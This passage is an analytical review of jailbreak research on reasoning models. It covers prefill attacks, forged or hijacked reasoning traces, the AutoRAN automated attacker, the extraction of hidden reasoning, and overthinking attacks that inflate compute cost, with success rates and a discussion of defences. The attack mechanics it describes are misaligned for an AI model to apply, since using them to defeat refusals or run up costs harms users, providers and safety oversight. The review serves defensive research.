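Jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy by an average of 33.1%, but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort. If both models normally answered 60% of questions correctly, Haiku would drop to about 40% and Opus to about 55%. Much of the difference comes from decoding, as Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The jailbreaks without ciphers reduced accuracy very little for every model more capable than Haiku.

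Poor answers therefore offer less protection as models improve, though the study may understate how much answer quality an attacker loses. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best score, which an attacker without an answer key can't do. Answering a multiple-choice question also takes far less encoded text than writing out a procedure. Rivasseau found frequent spelling mistakes in the models' encoded answers. A human reader can usually correct these, but they may stop a computer program from running. In a preliminary test that required the model to act as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%.

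## What changes when the attacker can write part of the model's output?

An attacker who can write the beginning of the model's output can leave the request in plain English, because the attack changes the text that the model has to continue. A disguised request, by contrast, has to be decoded correctly by the model, and the disguise often makes the answer worse.

### How a prefill works

In a prefill attack, the attacker fixes the first k tokens of the output, written ŷ₁ to ŷₖ. The model makes its first free choice at position k + 1, given those tokens and the request x:

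yₖ₊₁ ~ p(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

Safety training makes a model very likely to refuse straight after a harmful request, but has less influence on how the model continues a reply that already agrees to help.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its output with very little code, because their own software assembles the text that the model continues. Several companies have removed prefill from their APIs. *J-Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence, distinguishes short prefills, such as an agreement to help, from deep ones that contain several sentences or part of the answer.

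Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined the attack inside small chat models that answer without reasoning first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, prefilling the reply with a few agreeable words reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe that read the activations at the end of each request gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the harmful requests that the model answered after the prefill, and 0.055 to harmless ones. The prefill can't affect these scores, because the model processes the request before it reaches the prefill. So the model still represented the requests as harmful when it answered them. A cipher or a mathematical rewrite, by contrast, may hide the harm from the model.

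Kwon then tried to restore the refusals by adding a "harm direction" to the activations during the prefill and the next 18 tokens of the reply. Adding it over the first half of this window restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as many as adding it over the whole window. Adding it over the second half restored refusal in only 6%, even at double strength. A random direction of the same size restored about 14%, so some of the effect comes from disruption alone, but the outcome clearly depends on the first few words.

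A prefill could work by suppressing some safety mechanism, or the model could be continuing the prefill as it would any other text. To find out which, Kwon took a base model, which has had no safety training, and blocked the early reply's attention to the prefill. The share of replies with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The prefill therefore had a similar effect on a model with no refusal training to suppress, which suggests that ordinary next-token prediction is the main cause.

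### The largest test on open-weight models

In February 2026, the non-profit research institute FAR.AI published the broadest study of the attack, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026). The researchers tested 23 strategies on 50 models from six developers, using 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried five versions of each strategy per request and counted the strategy as successful if any version produced a reply that two automated judges both rated strongly helpful to the attacker. They did not show the judges the prefill, so it could not count as harmful output.

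The best single strategy against each model had a success rate of 74% on GLM-4.7 and over 90% on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and the version of Qwen3-Next that answers directly. Qwen3-Next Thinking, the reasoning version, was more resistant, at about 32%. An attacker who could try all 23 strategies succeeded on nearly every request to most models, and on 75% of requests to Qwen3-Next Thinking.

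Trying every prefill takes up to 115 attempts per request, so Struppek and colleagues also gave each model 115 attempts without a prefill. In those attempts, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests, which leaves little room for a prefill to raise the rate. Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently without a prefill, so their results are better evidence that the attack itself works.

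The wording of the prefill made a large difference. Averaged over six recent models, a generic agreement to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, while an agreement that named the task succeeded on 47.1%. Text that imitated internal system messages had the highest success rate, at 73.7%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family, and among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models the larger ones were more vulnerable.

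For most of the reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of the trace. The model then often wrote the harmful material in its trace but refused in its answer. They count this as a success because the material was usually well organised and a person running the model can read the trace. A judge that read only the final answer would have recorded many of these attacks as failures.

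### What happened when gpt-oss skipped its reasoning

OpenAI's gpt-oss models resisted most of the text that the researchers put in their reasoning traces. With all 23 strategies available, the attack succeeded on only 25% of requests to gpt-oss-120b, which usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the answer instead, the success rate rose to at least 99% on both gpt-oss models, so evidently little of their protection remained without the reasoning.

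The models resisted prefilled reasoning only when the text was generic. gpt-oss tends to start its trace with a short safety assessment. When the researchers prefilled an imitation of this assessment with a favourable verdict, they succeeded on 92.2% of requests with a single strategy. A similar imitation raised the success rate on Qwen3-Next Thinking to 54.8%, or 83.8% if the reasoning ended immediately afterward.

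Skipping the reasoning also makes a model less capable. With an empty trace, gpt-oss-120b's score on mathematics problems fell from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefill. Imitating the model's own safety assessment lowered the score by only 4.8 points, since the model could still reason. An attacker who wants factual information may not care about the loss, but it matters for tasks that require reasoning.

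An attacker who has the weights could also edit the model so that it no longer refuses, and Struppek and colleagues compared this with prefilling. The edited models gave harmful replies to 78% to 98% of requests. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, preferred gpt-oss-120b's prefilled replies to those of its edited version in 87% of comparisons. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it preferred the edited versions' replies in 86% and 92% of comparisons. Nobody checked whether the harmful instructions in either set of replies were correct.

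### Prefilling the reasoning, the answer, or both

A September 2026 experiment by Brůna and colleagues separates the effects of prefilling the reasoning from those of prefilling the answer. The answer started with no prefill, a fixed agreement, or an agreement that named the task, each with or without injected malicious reasoning. They tried all six combinations on 100 AdvBench requests with each of three models, for 1,800 planned cases.

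The table gives the percentage of hits, with partial hits in brackets. In a partial hit, the model wrote more than one sentence of harmful material and then stopped itself.

| Injected reasoning | Start of the answer | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 1 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| No | Fixed agreement | 78 (1) | 19 (22) | 1 (2) |
| No | Agreement naming the task | 83 (0) | 56 (2) | 1 (1) |
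| Yes | None | 1 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Yes | Fixed agreement | 99 (0) | 65 (3) | 1 (8) |
| Yes | Agreement naming the task | 97 (0) | 76 (1) | 0 (5) |

Injected reasoning had no measurable effect on its own, but it made both kinds of answer prefill more effective on Gemini and DeepSeek. When DeepSeek's answer was prefilled with the fixed agreement, adding the reasoning raised the attack's success rate from 19% to 65%. The two effects therefore don't simply add up, and the models evidently didn't ignore the injected text, even though they refused when it was used alone.

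Brůna and colleagues attribute this to where the text ends. The injected reasoning ends with a complete sentence, after which many continuations are plausible, including a refusal. The answer prefill breaks off just before the harmful content, so the obvious continuation is that content. This explanation is sensible, but they did not measure next-token probabilities. Besides ending mid-sentence, the answer prefill also commits the model to helping.

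Of the three models, only DeepSeek has an interface with a separate field for editing the reasoning trace. For Gemini and Claude, the researchers injected made-up reasoning at the start of the visible answer. The zero for DeepSeek is therefore the only direct evidence about text in a model's actual reasoning channel.

DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged all the replies, including its own. One of the researchers rescored 100 of them by hand and agreed with 92% of its ratings. Few of the disagreements were about whether an attack had succeeded. The large differences in the table are therefore credible, but a gap of a few points could come from judging errors.

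Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded 1%, which shows that a model can resist prefills even when the interface accepts them. Its 8% rate of partial hits suggests that it sometimes begins to comply and then recovers. Brůna and colleagues note that Anthropic evaluates its models for susceptibility to prefills, but the experiment can't show which part of the training or software caused this resistance.

### Making the reasoning look finished

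An attacker who can't write the output may still be able to imitate it in the user message. Chen and colleagues targeted the switch from reasoning to answering, with four attacks:

- Enforced Stage Transition imitates a completed reasoning stage that has found the request acceptable.
- Coercive Optimization uses the model's weights to search for a string that makes it start answering at once.
- Fake Over-Refusal rewords the request to resemble a harmless question that only sounds dangerous.
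- Reasoning Hijack replaces the short verdict with a detailed plan for carrying out the request.

The next table shows StrongREJECT results for three of the attacks. The success rate is an average over four judges, and the harm score runs from 0 to 100. Without an attack, both models scored zero on both measures.

| Attack | gpt-oss-20b: success | gpt-oss-20b: harm | gpt-oss-120b: success | gpt-oss-120b: harm |
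|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced Stage Transition | 62% | 49 | 86% | 67 |
| Fake Over-Refusal | 86% | 51 | 94% | 58 |
| Reasoning Hijack | 89% | 66 | 92% | 64 |

These averages combine scoring methods that sometimes gave different results. For Fake Over-Refusal on gpt-oss-20b, a search for refusal phrases counted nearly every reply as a success, while HarmBench's classifier counted 67%. Raising the reasoning effort didn't help, as the success rates of Fake Over-Refusal and Reasoning Hijack stayed above 85% at every setting.

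Enforced Stage Transition includes the special tokens that mark the model's reasoning. If the software treats these tokens as genuine when a user types them, the text after them is no different from a prefill, and the user has in effect written part of the output. Coercive Optimization succeeded on 67% to 75% of requests to gpt-oss-20b, depending on the collection, even though its strings contained none of these tokens. The replies were less harmful, with average scores of 23 to 38.

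The forged verdict matters as well as the structure. When Chen and colleagues left the imitated reasoning empty, the attack's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 66.5% to 6%. Struppek and colleagues reached at least 99% with empty reasoning, but they also wrote the start of the answer and allowed many more attempts. Together, the results suggest that empty reasoning alone isn't enough to make gpt-oss comply.

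### Results on other models

Chen and colleagues also tested two small models trained specifically to reason about safety. TARS learned this through reinforcement learning, and SafeChain learned it from examples of safe reasoning. Neither complied with plain harmful requests, but both training methods left the models vulnerable to attack. Imitating a finished reasoning stage succeeded 83% of the time on TARS and 97% on SafeChain, while Reasoning Hijack succeeded 95% of the time on TARS and 98% on SafeChain.

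The attacks' success varied more on other models. Enforced Stage Transition scored below 2% on StrongREJECT against Phi-4-reasoning-plus, so some models still refuse after a trace that looks finished. On Phi-4, a small Qwen3 model and a distilled DeepSeek model, Reasoning Hijack did better than the other attacks tested.

For closed models, the researchers used only the two attacks that need neither weights nor special tokens. They ran both on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests:

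| Model | Fake Over-Refusal: success | Fake Over-Refusal: harm | Reasoning Hijack: success | Reasoning Hijack: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 46% | 14 | 65% | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 33% | 20 | 47% | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 17 | 38% | 14 |

A reply counted as a success if its StrongREJECT score exceeded a low threshold of 0.1 out of 1. Reasoning Hijack's 38 successes on Claude Opus 4.8 averaged at most 0.139 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.37, even if every failure scored zero. The corresponding limit for GPT-5.4-nano is about 0.65. There is also no baseline for plain requests, so some of the low-scoring successes may not be due to the attack. These models can produce some harmful content under attack, but the replies from Opus were much less harmful on average than those from gpt-oss.

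### Swapping the reasoning inside the model

To test whether the injected reasoning causes the outcome, Chen and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b two versions of each of 50 harmful requests, one with injected reasoning that led to compliance and one with injected reasoning that led to refusal. They copied the activations at the reasoning positions from one run into the other, and the outcome flipped in all 50 cases. Swapping the activations at a single layer in the first half of the network was enough to flip the outcome, while the later layers had no independent effect.

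This is strong evidence that the injected reasoning controlled the outcome in these cases. It fits the finding by Yamaguchi and colleagues that gpt-oss-20b's answers hardly vary once its trace is fixed. But the researchers had chosen pairs in which the reasoning led to opposite outcomes, so we can't infer from the 50 out of 50 result how often injected reasoning would determine the answer in general.

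Chen and colleagues also replayed the model's own reasoning as user input and found exactly the same next-token probabilities. The probabilities had to match because the tokens and their positions were identical. The researchers take the match as evidence that the model cannot distinguish injected text from its own, but the experiment doesn't test whether a model can recognise text that it would not have written.

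The effect also occurs outside safety. When the researchers injected reasoning towards a wrong answer to a factual question, gpt-oss-20b gave that answer in 16 of 20 cases. A model that bases its answers on its reasoning will be vulnerable to false reasoning unless it learns when to doubt its reasoning.

### Three simple filters

The most obvious defence is to stop users from typing the special tokens. Chen and colleagues tested three filters. One removed the tokens from the input, another altered them so they no longer worked, and the third rejected any output without a complete reasoning stage followed by an answer. The table gives success rates on gpt-oss-20b, as judged by the StrongREJECT evaluator alone.

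| Attack | No filter | Tokens removed | Tokens altered | Output structure checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced Stage Transition | 68% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| The same attack, redesigned without tokens | – | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Coercive Optimization | – | 27% | 27% | 34% |
| Fake Over-Refusal | 96% | 34% | 36% | 40% |
| Reasoning Hijack | 93% | 85% | 84% | 54% |

All three filters stopped the original Enforced Stage Transition. The redesigned version is an adaptive attack, meaning it takes the defence into account. It uses no special tokens and asks the model for a very brief reasoning stage, which satisfies the structural check.

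The researchers rightly conclude that simple filters are insufficient, but the filters achieved more than this suggests. They cut Fake Over-Refusal's success rate from 96% to between 34% and 40%, probably because Chen and colleagues had combined the attack with the imitated transition. Coercive Optimization also did much worse with filters than the 67% to 75% it reached without them, which is puzzling because it uses no special tokens.

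The 85% for Reasoning Hijack is also the least certain number in the table. With the tokens removed, Llama Guard, a classifier made by Meta, labeled 50% of the same replies harmful, and HarmBench's classifier labeled 24% harmful. The attack still worked despite the filter, but it may have produced much less usable material than before.

### Can a model recover from thoughts that aren't its own?

Reasoning models often check their work, but an injected passage can derail them even when they are able to recognize it as irrelevant. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, using distilled DeepSeek-R1 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked whether a passage of reasoning addressed the question, the larger models were almost always right. The researchers then inserted the same passages into the models'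 own traces and left the reasoning unfinished, so that the models could change course. Accuracy fell by as much as 92% of its original level.

Larger models recovered less well from short interruptions. When the trace contained only the first tenth of an irrelevant passage, the smallest model performed about 1.3 times as well as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. In 28 of 30 failures, the 70-billion-parameter model continued the irrelevant line of thought. It rechecked its reasoning in 29 of the 30, but only for details within the wrong problem. Telling the models in advance to watch for mistakes made almost no difference.

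The researchers also tried this as a jailbreak. The user asked a harmless question, but the trace contained a harmful one from HarmBench and text encouraging the model to answer it. The smallest model in each of the three families resisted best. When the harmful question and encouragement were in the user's message instead, the larger DeepSeek models were more robust. A larger model may be better at continuing whatever line of thought it finds in its trace, while its safety training mainly covers requests from users.

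These models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and more recent models can sometimes detect that someone has edited their output. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models passages that argued against their usual preferences on trivial questions, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games. Using trivial questions kept the models' safety training from affecting the results. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the passages as not its own, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its genuine output. With more thorough questioning, it detected 95% of the altered reasoning.

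Detecting inserted text and resisting it were largely separate. Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference without recognizing the text as foreign, and sometimes recognized it but went along with it anyway. An unfamiliar style mainly made detection more likely, while an unwelcome conclusion mainly made resistance more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5's near-immunity in the factorial experiment therefore doesn't show that it noticed the prefill. It may have rejected the harmful content regardless of who wrote it.

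### Why does forged reasoning work in a user message but not in the trace?

The factorial experiment seems to contradict the results of CoT Forgery. Text in the model's own reasoning channel ought to be more persuasive than the same kind of text in a user message. Yet it had no effect by itself, while CoT Forgery, which puts the text in a user message, succeeded on more than 80% of requests to gpt-oss and o4-mini.

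The two studies have no models in common, and the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show that vulnerability varies widely between models. But this variation is unlikely to fully explain the studies' different results, because Gemini and DeepSeek were highly vulnerable when the attacker prefilled the answer.

The style of the text also differed. CoT Forgery imitates the target's own reasoning, and Ye and colleagues found that it mostly failed without that style. Brůna and colleagues used Wizard-Vicuna-30B, an older uncensored chat model, to write their injected reasoning. This reasoning was not written to match the targets' style, and it read as an openly malicious plan, with no claim that the request was allowed. If a model recognises its own reasoning by style, the targets would not have recognised this text as theirs, despite its position.

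Struppek and colleagues' results for gpt-oss support this explanation, since they involve a single family of models. Generic text in the reasoning channel succeeded on 25% of requests, while text imitating the model's own safety assessment succeeded on 92%. The second figure is close to what CoT Forgery achieved from a user message, so little conflict remains for gpt-oss. However, the imitation also contained a favourable verdict, and nobody has tested placing a verdict in the trace in a style unlike the model's own.

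Where the prefilled text ends probably matters too. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning, which will often stop mid-thought. The words came from a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters that gave safe answers to only 14% of StrongREJECT requests. The share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35% for the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, and from 95% to 77% for a small Qwen3 model. Prefilling the reasoning can therefore make a model's answers less safe even when the answer itself isn't prefilled.

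Part of the drop in Qwen3's share of safe answers may come from being given another model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is harmful. When the reasoning came from the safest DeepSeek model, Qwen3's share still fell to 84%. But that DeepSeek model itself gave unsafe answers to more than a quarter of the requests, so some of its reasoning was probably harmful too.

CoT Forgery succeeds even though its forged trace reaches a conclusion and the model can still reason and refuse afterward, so an unfinished ending can't explain its success. The position of the forged text may help. Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal from the first token of the trace, before the model had written any reasoning. A forgery in the user message comes before that point and can influence the model's initial leaning, while text injected into the trace comes after it. No experiment has yet tested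 this by putting the same forged text in both places on the same model.

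## Does showing the reasoning help attackers?

An attacker who wants to forge a model's reasoning needs to know how that reasoning is usually written, and a displayed trace provides examples. Kuo and colleagues based the forged text in H-CoT on reasoning that o1 displayed. A displayed trace can also help attackers who don't forge reasoning, by showing them why an attempt failed.

A bare refusal looks much the same whatever caused it, but a trace may show which rule the model applied. Suppose a model could refuse a request for any of eight reasons, and the attacker has a rewording to deal with each one. Trying them in random order takes 4.5 attempts on average, but an attacker who can read the reason in the trace needs only one. Zhao and colleagues also note that attackers can exploit refusal criteria revealed in a trace.

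The trace may also suggest how close the model came to complying. This clue is less reliable, because Ri and colleagues found that most of the back-and-forth in a trace has no effect on the answer.

### How AutoRAN learns from a refusal

Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRAN*, automated this kind of trial and error. They used a version of Qwen3-8B that someone had altered so that it refuses fewer than 2% of harmful requests. This attacking model outlines how it would carry out the request, with no safety check, and works the outline into an innocent-looking setting such as a lesson. Its next step depends on the target's reply:

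- If the target refuses without showing any reasoning, the attacking model starts again with a different setting.
- If the target refuses and shows its reasoning, the attacking model looks for the concern and adds a justification that answers it.
- If the target answers too vaguely, the attacking model makes the request more explicit.

Each new prompt starts a fresh conversation, and the attack stops after ten attempts. The attacking model also scores the answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as a success.

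The researchers tested AutoRAN on o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using 50 requests from AdvBench, 50 from HarmBench and 54 from StrongREJECT. AutoRAN's own judge scored the attack as successful on every request to every model. When GPT-4o rescored the same answers, the success rates were between 88% and 100%, while Llama Guard classed 62% to 96% of the answers as unsafe. The lowest rates were on HarmBench, where AutoRAN often produced an outline instead of the finished text requested.

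Most of these attacks succeeded without help from the trace. Successful attacks took an average of 1.00 to 1.06 attempts on o3 and 1.02 to 1.11 on Gemini, so nearly all of them worked before the attacker had seen any reply. Attackers had much use for the feedback only on the more resistant models. On o4-mini, for example, the first attempt succeeded for 38 of the 50 AdvBench requests and 31 of the 50 HarmBench requests, and one request needed nine attempts.

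Liang and colleagues also tried to measure how the first prompt changes a model's reasoning. They took the first 48 tokens of the trace that Qwen3-8B wrote for a plain harmful request, which dealt with safety, and the first 48 that it wrote for AutoRAN's version, which dealt with the task. They then computed how likely each opening was after each prompt:

average log-probability = (1/48) × Σ log P(token i | prompt, earlier tokens)

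Over ten requests, switching to AutoRAN's prompt lowered this average from −0.85 to −2.50 for the safety opening and raised it from −3.74 to −0.89 for the task opening. A typical token's probability therefore fell from 43% to 8% in the safety opening and rose from 2% to 41% in the task opening. However, each opening came from one of the two prompts, so it was bound to be more likely after that prompt. The result confirms that AutoRAN's prompt changes how the reasoning begins, but we can't conclude much from the size of the shift.

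### The same attack with the trace hidden

The most useful experiment in the paper repeats the attack on two models without letting the attacker see any reasoning. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Target | Requests | Success with trace | Success without trace | Average attempts with trace | Average attempts without trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | AdvBench | 100% | 96% | 1.70 | 1.86 |
| o4-mini | StrongREJECT | 96.3% | 94.4% | 1.35 | 1.42 |
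| o4-mini | HarmBench | 100% | 96% | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AdvBench | 96% | 92% | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | StrongREJECT | 94.4% | 90.7% | 1.56 | 1.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | HarmBench | 92% | 86% | 1.76 | 1.98 |

With the trace hidden, the attack succeeded on one to three fewer requests in each of the six comparisons. Across both models, successes fell from 297 to 285 out of 308. Chance could explain any one of these differences, but all six go in the same direction, and the number of attempts rose in every comparison.

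The attacker could usually succeed without the reasoning trace. On HarmBench, 14 of the 50 successful attacks on o4-mini (28%) involved answering the concerns in its reasoning. When that option was removed, only two fewer attacks succeeded, so the attacking model must have found another method in most of those 14 cases.

These figures may understate how much seeing the trace helps attackers. Success rates were already above 90%, so the trace could raise them only slightly. But hiding the trace roughly doubled the number of failed attacks, from 11 to 23, and the effect might be larger on a model that resists the attack more often.

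The attacker saw only summaries of o4-mini's reasoning, because OpenAI doesn't show the raw text, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*. The slightly larger drops for Claude are consistent with full text helping attackers more than summaries do, but they could also come from other differences between the models.

### Lower success rates in a later test

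AutoRAN did much worse in Zhao and colleagues' rerun, with success rates of 5% to 69%. On o4-mini, the only model attacked in both studies, it succeeded 100% of the time in the original and 47% in the rerun.

Different judges may account for part of this gap, particularly if Zhao and colleagues' judge was stricter about outlines. But in the original study, another outside judge using the Mousetrap paper's scoring rules still accepted 98% of o4-mini's HarmBench answers. The rerun also used more requests, and it may have been a weaker implementation, as later versions of H-CoT sometimes were. Neither paper settles the matter, so "near 100%" is best read as the result AutoRAN's inventors got under their own scoring.

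The rerun shows no clear link between revealing a model's reasoning and the attack's success. Grok 3 Mini's raw traces were accessible, according to Box's *xai grok 3 mini beta model card*, but AutoRAN did slightly worse on it (61%) than on Gemini 2.5 Pro (69%), which offers summaries. Claude 4 Sonnet also showed summaries, and it resisted the attack almost completely. Differences in safety training could easily outweigh any effect of showing the trace.

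The same problem affects *SAGE-CoT*, an anonymous conference submission about an attack that needs no access to traces. The target model writes its own instructions for decoding a disguised request, and the attacker sends it the request with those instructions. On 50 AdvBench requests, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on o3-mini and 56% on GPT-5, where traces are hidden, and 94% on DeepSeek-V3.1, where they are visible.

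The paper also tests H-CoT, using the target's real traces where it displays them and its final answers where it doesn't. H-CoT succeeded 92% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.1 with real traces. With final answers, it succeeded 86% of the time on o3-mini but only 36% on GPT-5. The paper attributes these uneven results to H-CoT's need for traces. That doesn't easily explain the high rate on o3-mini, and GPT-5 was also the most resistant to the attack that needs no traces. The H-CoT rates for o1-mini, o3-mini and GPT-5 are identical to those that Li and colleagues reported on AdvBench, so the two papers may share these runs and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

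### What developers show

By late 2026, the large American developers had stopped giving ordinary customers the raw reasoning of their leading models. The table draws on Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Google's *Gemini thinking*, xAI's *Reasoning* and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, which all describe APIs.

| Developer | Reasoning a customer can read | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
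| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | Summary, on request | Encrypted |
| OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Summary, on request | Encrypted |
| Google (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | Summary, on request | Encrypted |
| xAI (Grok 4.7) | Summary | Encrypted |
| DeepSeek (V4) | Full text | Readable |

Google's newer Japanese page, *Gemini の思考*, describes the same combination of summary and encrypted text for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers can send the encrypted copy back with their next message, which lets the model continue from its earlier reasoning without Google having to store it.

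Jailbreaks don't seem to be the main reason for hiding traces. OpenAI sometimes deletes old reasoning from a conversation to guard against distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's outputs. It may also require a customer's organisation to verify its identity before providing summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse, which could include both distillation and jailbreaks. It also says leaving out the reasoning text lets the answer start sooner. Some of its newer models may refuse requests to repeat their reasoning in the answer. DeepSeek, by contrast, told customers in earlier documentation that they could "view, display, and distill" its model's reasoning.

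### What still gets out

A useful summary has to preserve the main points of the reasoning. Anthropic, which has a separate model write its summaries, says they keep the "key ideas". If the key idea in a trace is that the request breaks a particular rule, a good summary will probably include the rule. xAI's sample summary, for a physics problem about a projectile, contains the equations, the intermediate values and an explanation of why the launch angle doesn't matter. A summary this detailed would give AutoRAN most of what it needs to answer a model's objections.

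Summaries should do more to prevent forgery, because another model writes them and they don't preserve the raw trace's style. Ye and colleagues' forgeries mostly failed once they lost that style. But hiding one model's traces doesn't keep its style secret if a related model displays similar ones. CoT Forgery worked well on o4-mini even though its traces are hidden, perhaps because anyone can read the traces of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

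Companies that hide a model's reasoning still report how many tokens it used, since customers pay for them. Attackers can therefore use Chain-of-Thought Hijacking without seeing the reasoning, because the attack's feedback includes the reasoning's length but not its text.

Encryption has also failed in practice. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered hidden traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026), and Qu, Yang and colleagues extracted reasoning from five proprietary models (*EchoCoT*, 2026). Neither team could compare its results with the models' real traces, but the recovered text was usually about as long as the companies' token counts implied. Panfilov and colleagues sometimes found hazardous information in the reasoning behind a safe refusal, so a developer that relies on hiding the reasoning can leak such information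 if the hiding fails.

None of these measures applies to open-weight models, since whoever runs the model can read its trace. Open-weight models also help attackers against closed ones. AutoRAN's first prompt comes from the reasoning of an altered Qwen model, and that prompt was usually enough to jailbreak o3 without any feedback.

### What hiding the trace costs

Readable reasoning helps people find mistakes. Google advises developers to study the reasoning summary when a Gemini model gives an unexpected answer, because it shows how the model broke down the task. Someone who sees only the answer may not be able to tell whether the model misread the question or made an error later.

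Users may also want to know what an agent was doing on their own computer. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna looked for the reasoning in saved session logs and found only encrypted text. McCanna notes that access to the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement with Anthropic.

Hiding the reasoning can create a privacy risk, because developers who post it in encrypted form cannot check it for secrets. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks of encrypted reasoning that developers had posted in public repositories and found 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

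Hiding the reasoning also keeps it from outside researchers. Much of the evidence about how models decide to refuse comes from open-weight models because researchers can read and edit their traces. For closed models, *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) had to extract the hidden reasoning before it could compare how the models work through problems. Developers can still monitor the hidden traces, but outsiders have to rely on the developers' account of what the monitoring finds.

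A reasoning trace is only useful for checking a model if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Unreal Thinking* cites a growing number of studies in which visible reasoning leaves out important factors or has little connection with the computation behind the answer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that companies increasingly use traces as audit logs, and that these audits are unsound if the traces are unfaithful.

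An unfaithful trace can also mislead an attacker by giving a false reason for a refusal. But the attacker can easily test that reason with another prompt, whereas an auditor often can't rerun the event under investigation. Unfaithfulness therefore weakens the case for showing the reasoning more than it hinders attackers.

### Choosing what to disclose

Present evidence suggests that hiding the reasoning trace is a weak defence against jailbreaks. It made AutoRAN slightly less successful and slightly slower, and several other attacks don't need the trace. A developer may still have good reasons to hide it, such as preventing distillation or keeping users from seeing harmful material in it. Showing a summary instead seems a reasonable compromise for those purposes, since users can still check the main steps, but it shouldn't count for much as evidence that a model is hard to jailbreak.

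A developer could also show reasoning for ordinary requests and withhold it when the model refuses. This would deny attackers the feedback that AutoRAN uses while preserving most of the benefit to users. It would not stop anyone from copying the model's style from harmless traces. It would also make it harder for people whose innocent requests were refused to find out why.

No published experiment seems to have compared the effects of showing attackers full traces, summaries and no reasoning on the same model with the same attack. An open-weight model would suit this test because researchers could control what the attacker sees. The attack would need to succeed only about half the time without the trace, so that seeing the reasoning could change the success rate, and the attacker would need the same number of attempts in each condition. A separate test could have attackers forge reasoning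 after seeing full traces, summaries or neither, since access to the raw text is most likely to matter for forgery.

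## How can an attacker make a model think far too long, and at what cost?

An overthinking attack makes a model reason for far too long, which raises the cost of running a service or slows it down. The answer is usually harmless and often correct, and the text that triggers the attack, such as a sudoku hidden in a web page, breaks no safety policy, so filters for harmful content miss it. Users may miss it too, since most large developers hide the full reasoning trace. Long reasoning may also weaken a model's refusals, but an overthinking attack causes harm without that effect.

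### Who pays for the extra reasoning?

Every reasoning token costs someone money, including the hidden ones. A provider that sells flat-rate subscriptions or offers free access bears the cost. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model pays for the tokens, while its own users usually pay a fixed fee or nothing. Developers who run a coding agent on their own account pay directly. Users also wait longer, even for normal requests, because these queue behind the attacker's.

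An attacker billed per token would pay for the extra reasoning. Sending expensive questions directly therefore makes sense mainly through free or flat-rate accounts, or through another company's application. Planting text in a web page avoids this cost, because other people's requests trigger the attack.

The cost of the reasoning is simple to calculate:

cost = number of queries × reasoning tokens per query × price per token

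At $10 per million tokens, 100,000 queries that use 1,000 reasoning tokens each cost $1,000. If an attack raises reasoning to 20,000 tokens per query, the same queries cost $20,000.

An attacker will rarely reach every query, though. If the attack multiplies the reasoning by m on a share f of the queries, the total bill grows by a factor of

1 + f × (m − 1)

With m = 20, an attack that reaches 1% of queries raises the bill from $1,000 to $1,190, and one that reaches 5% raises it to $1,950. A small m on a popular page can therefore cost more than a large m on a page that few people ask about.

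### Hard problems hidden in web pages

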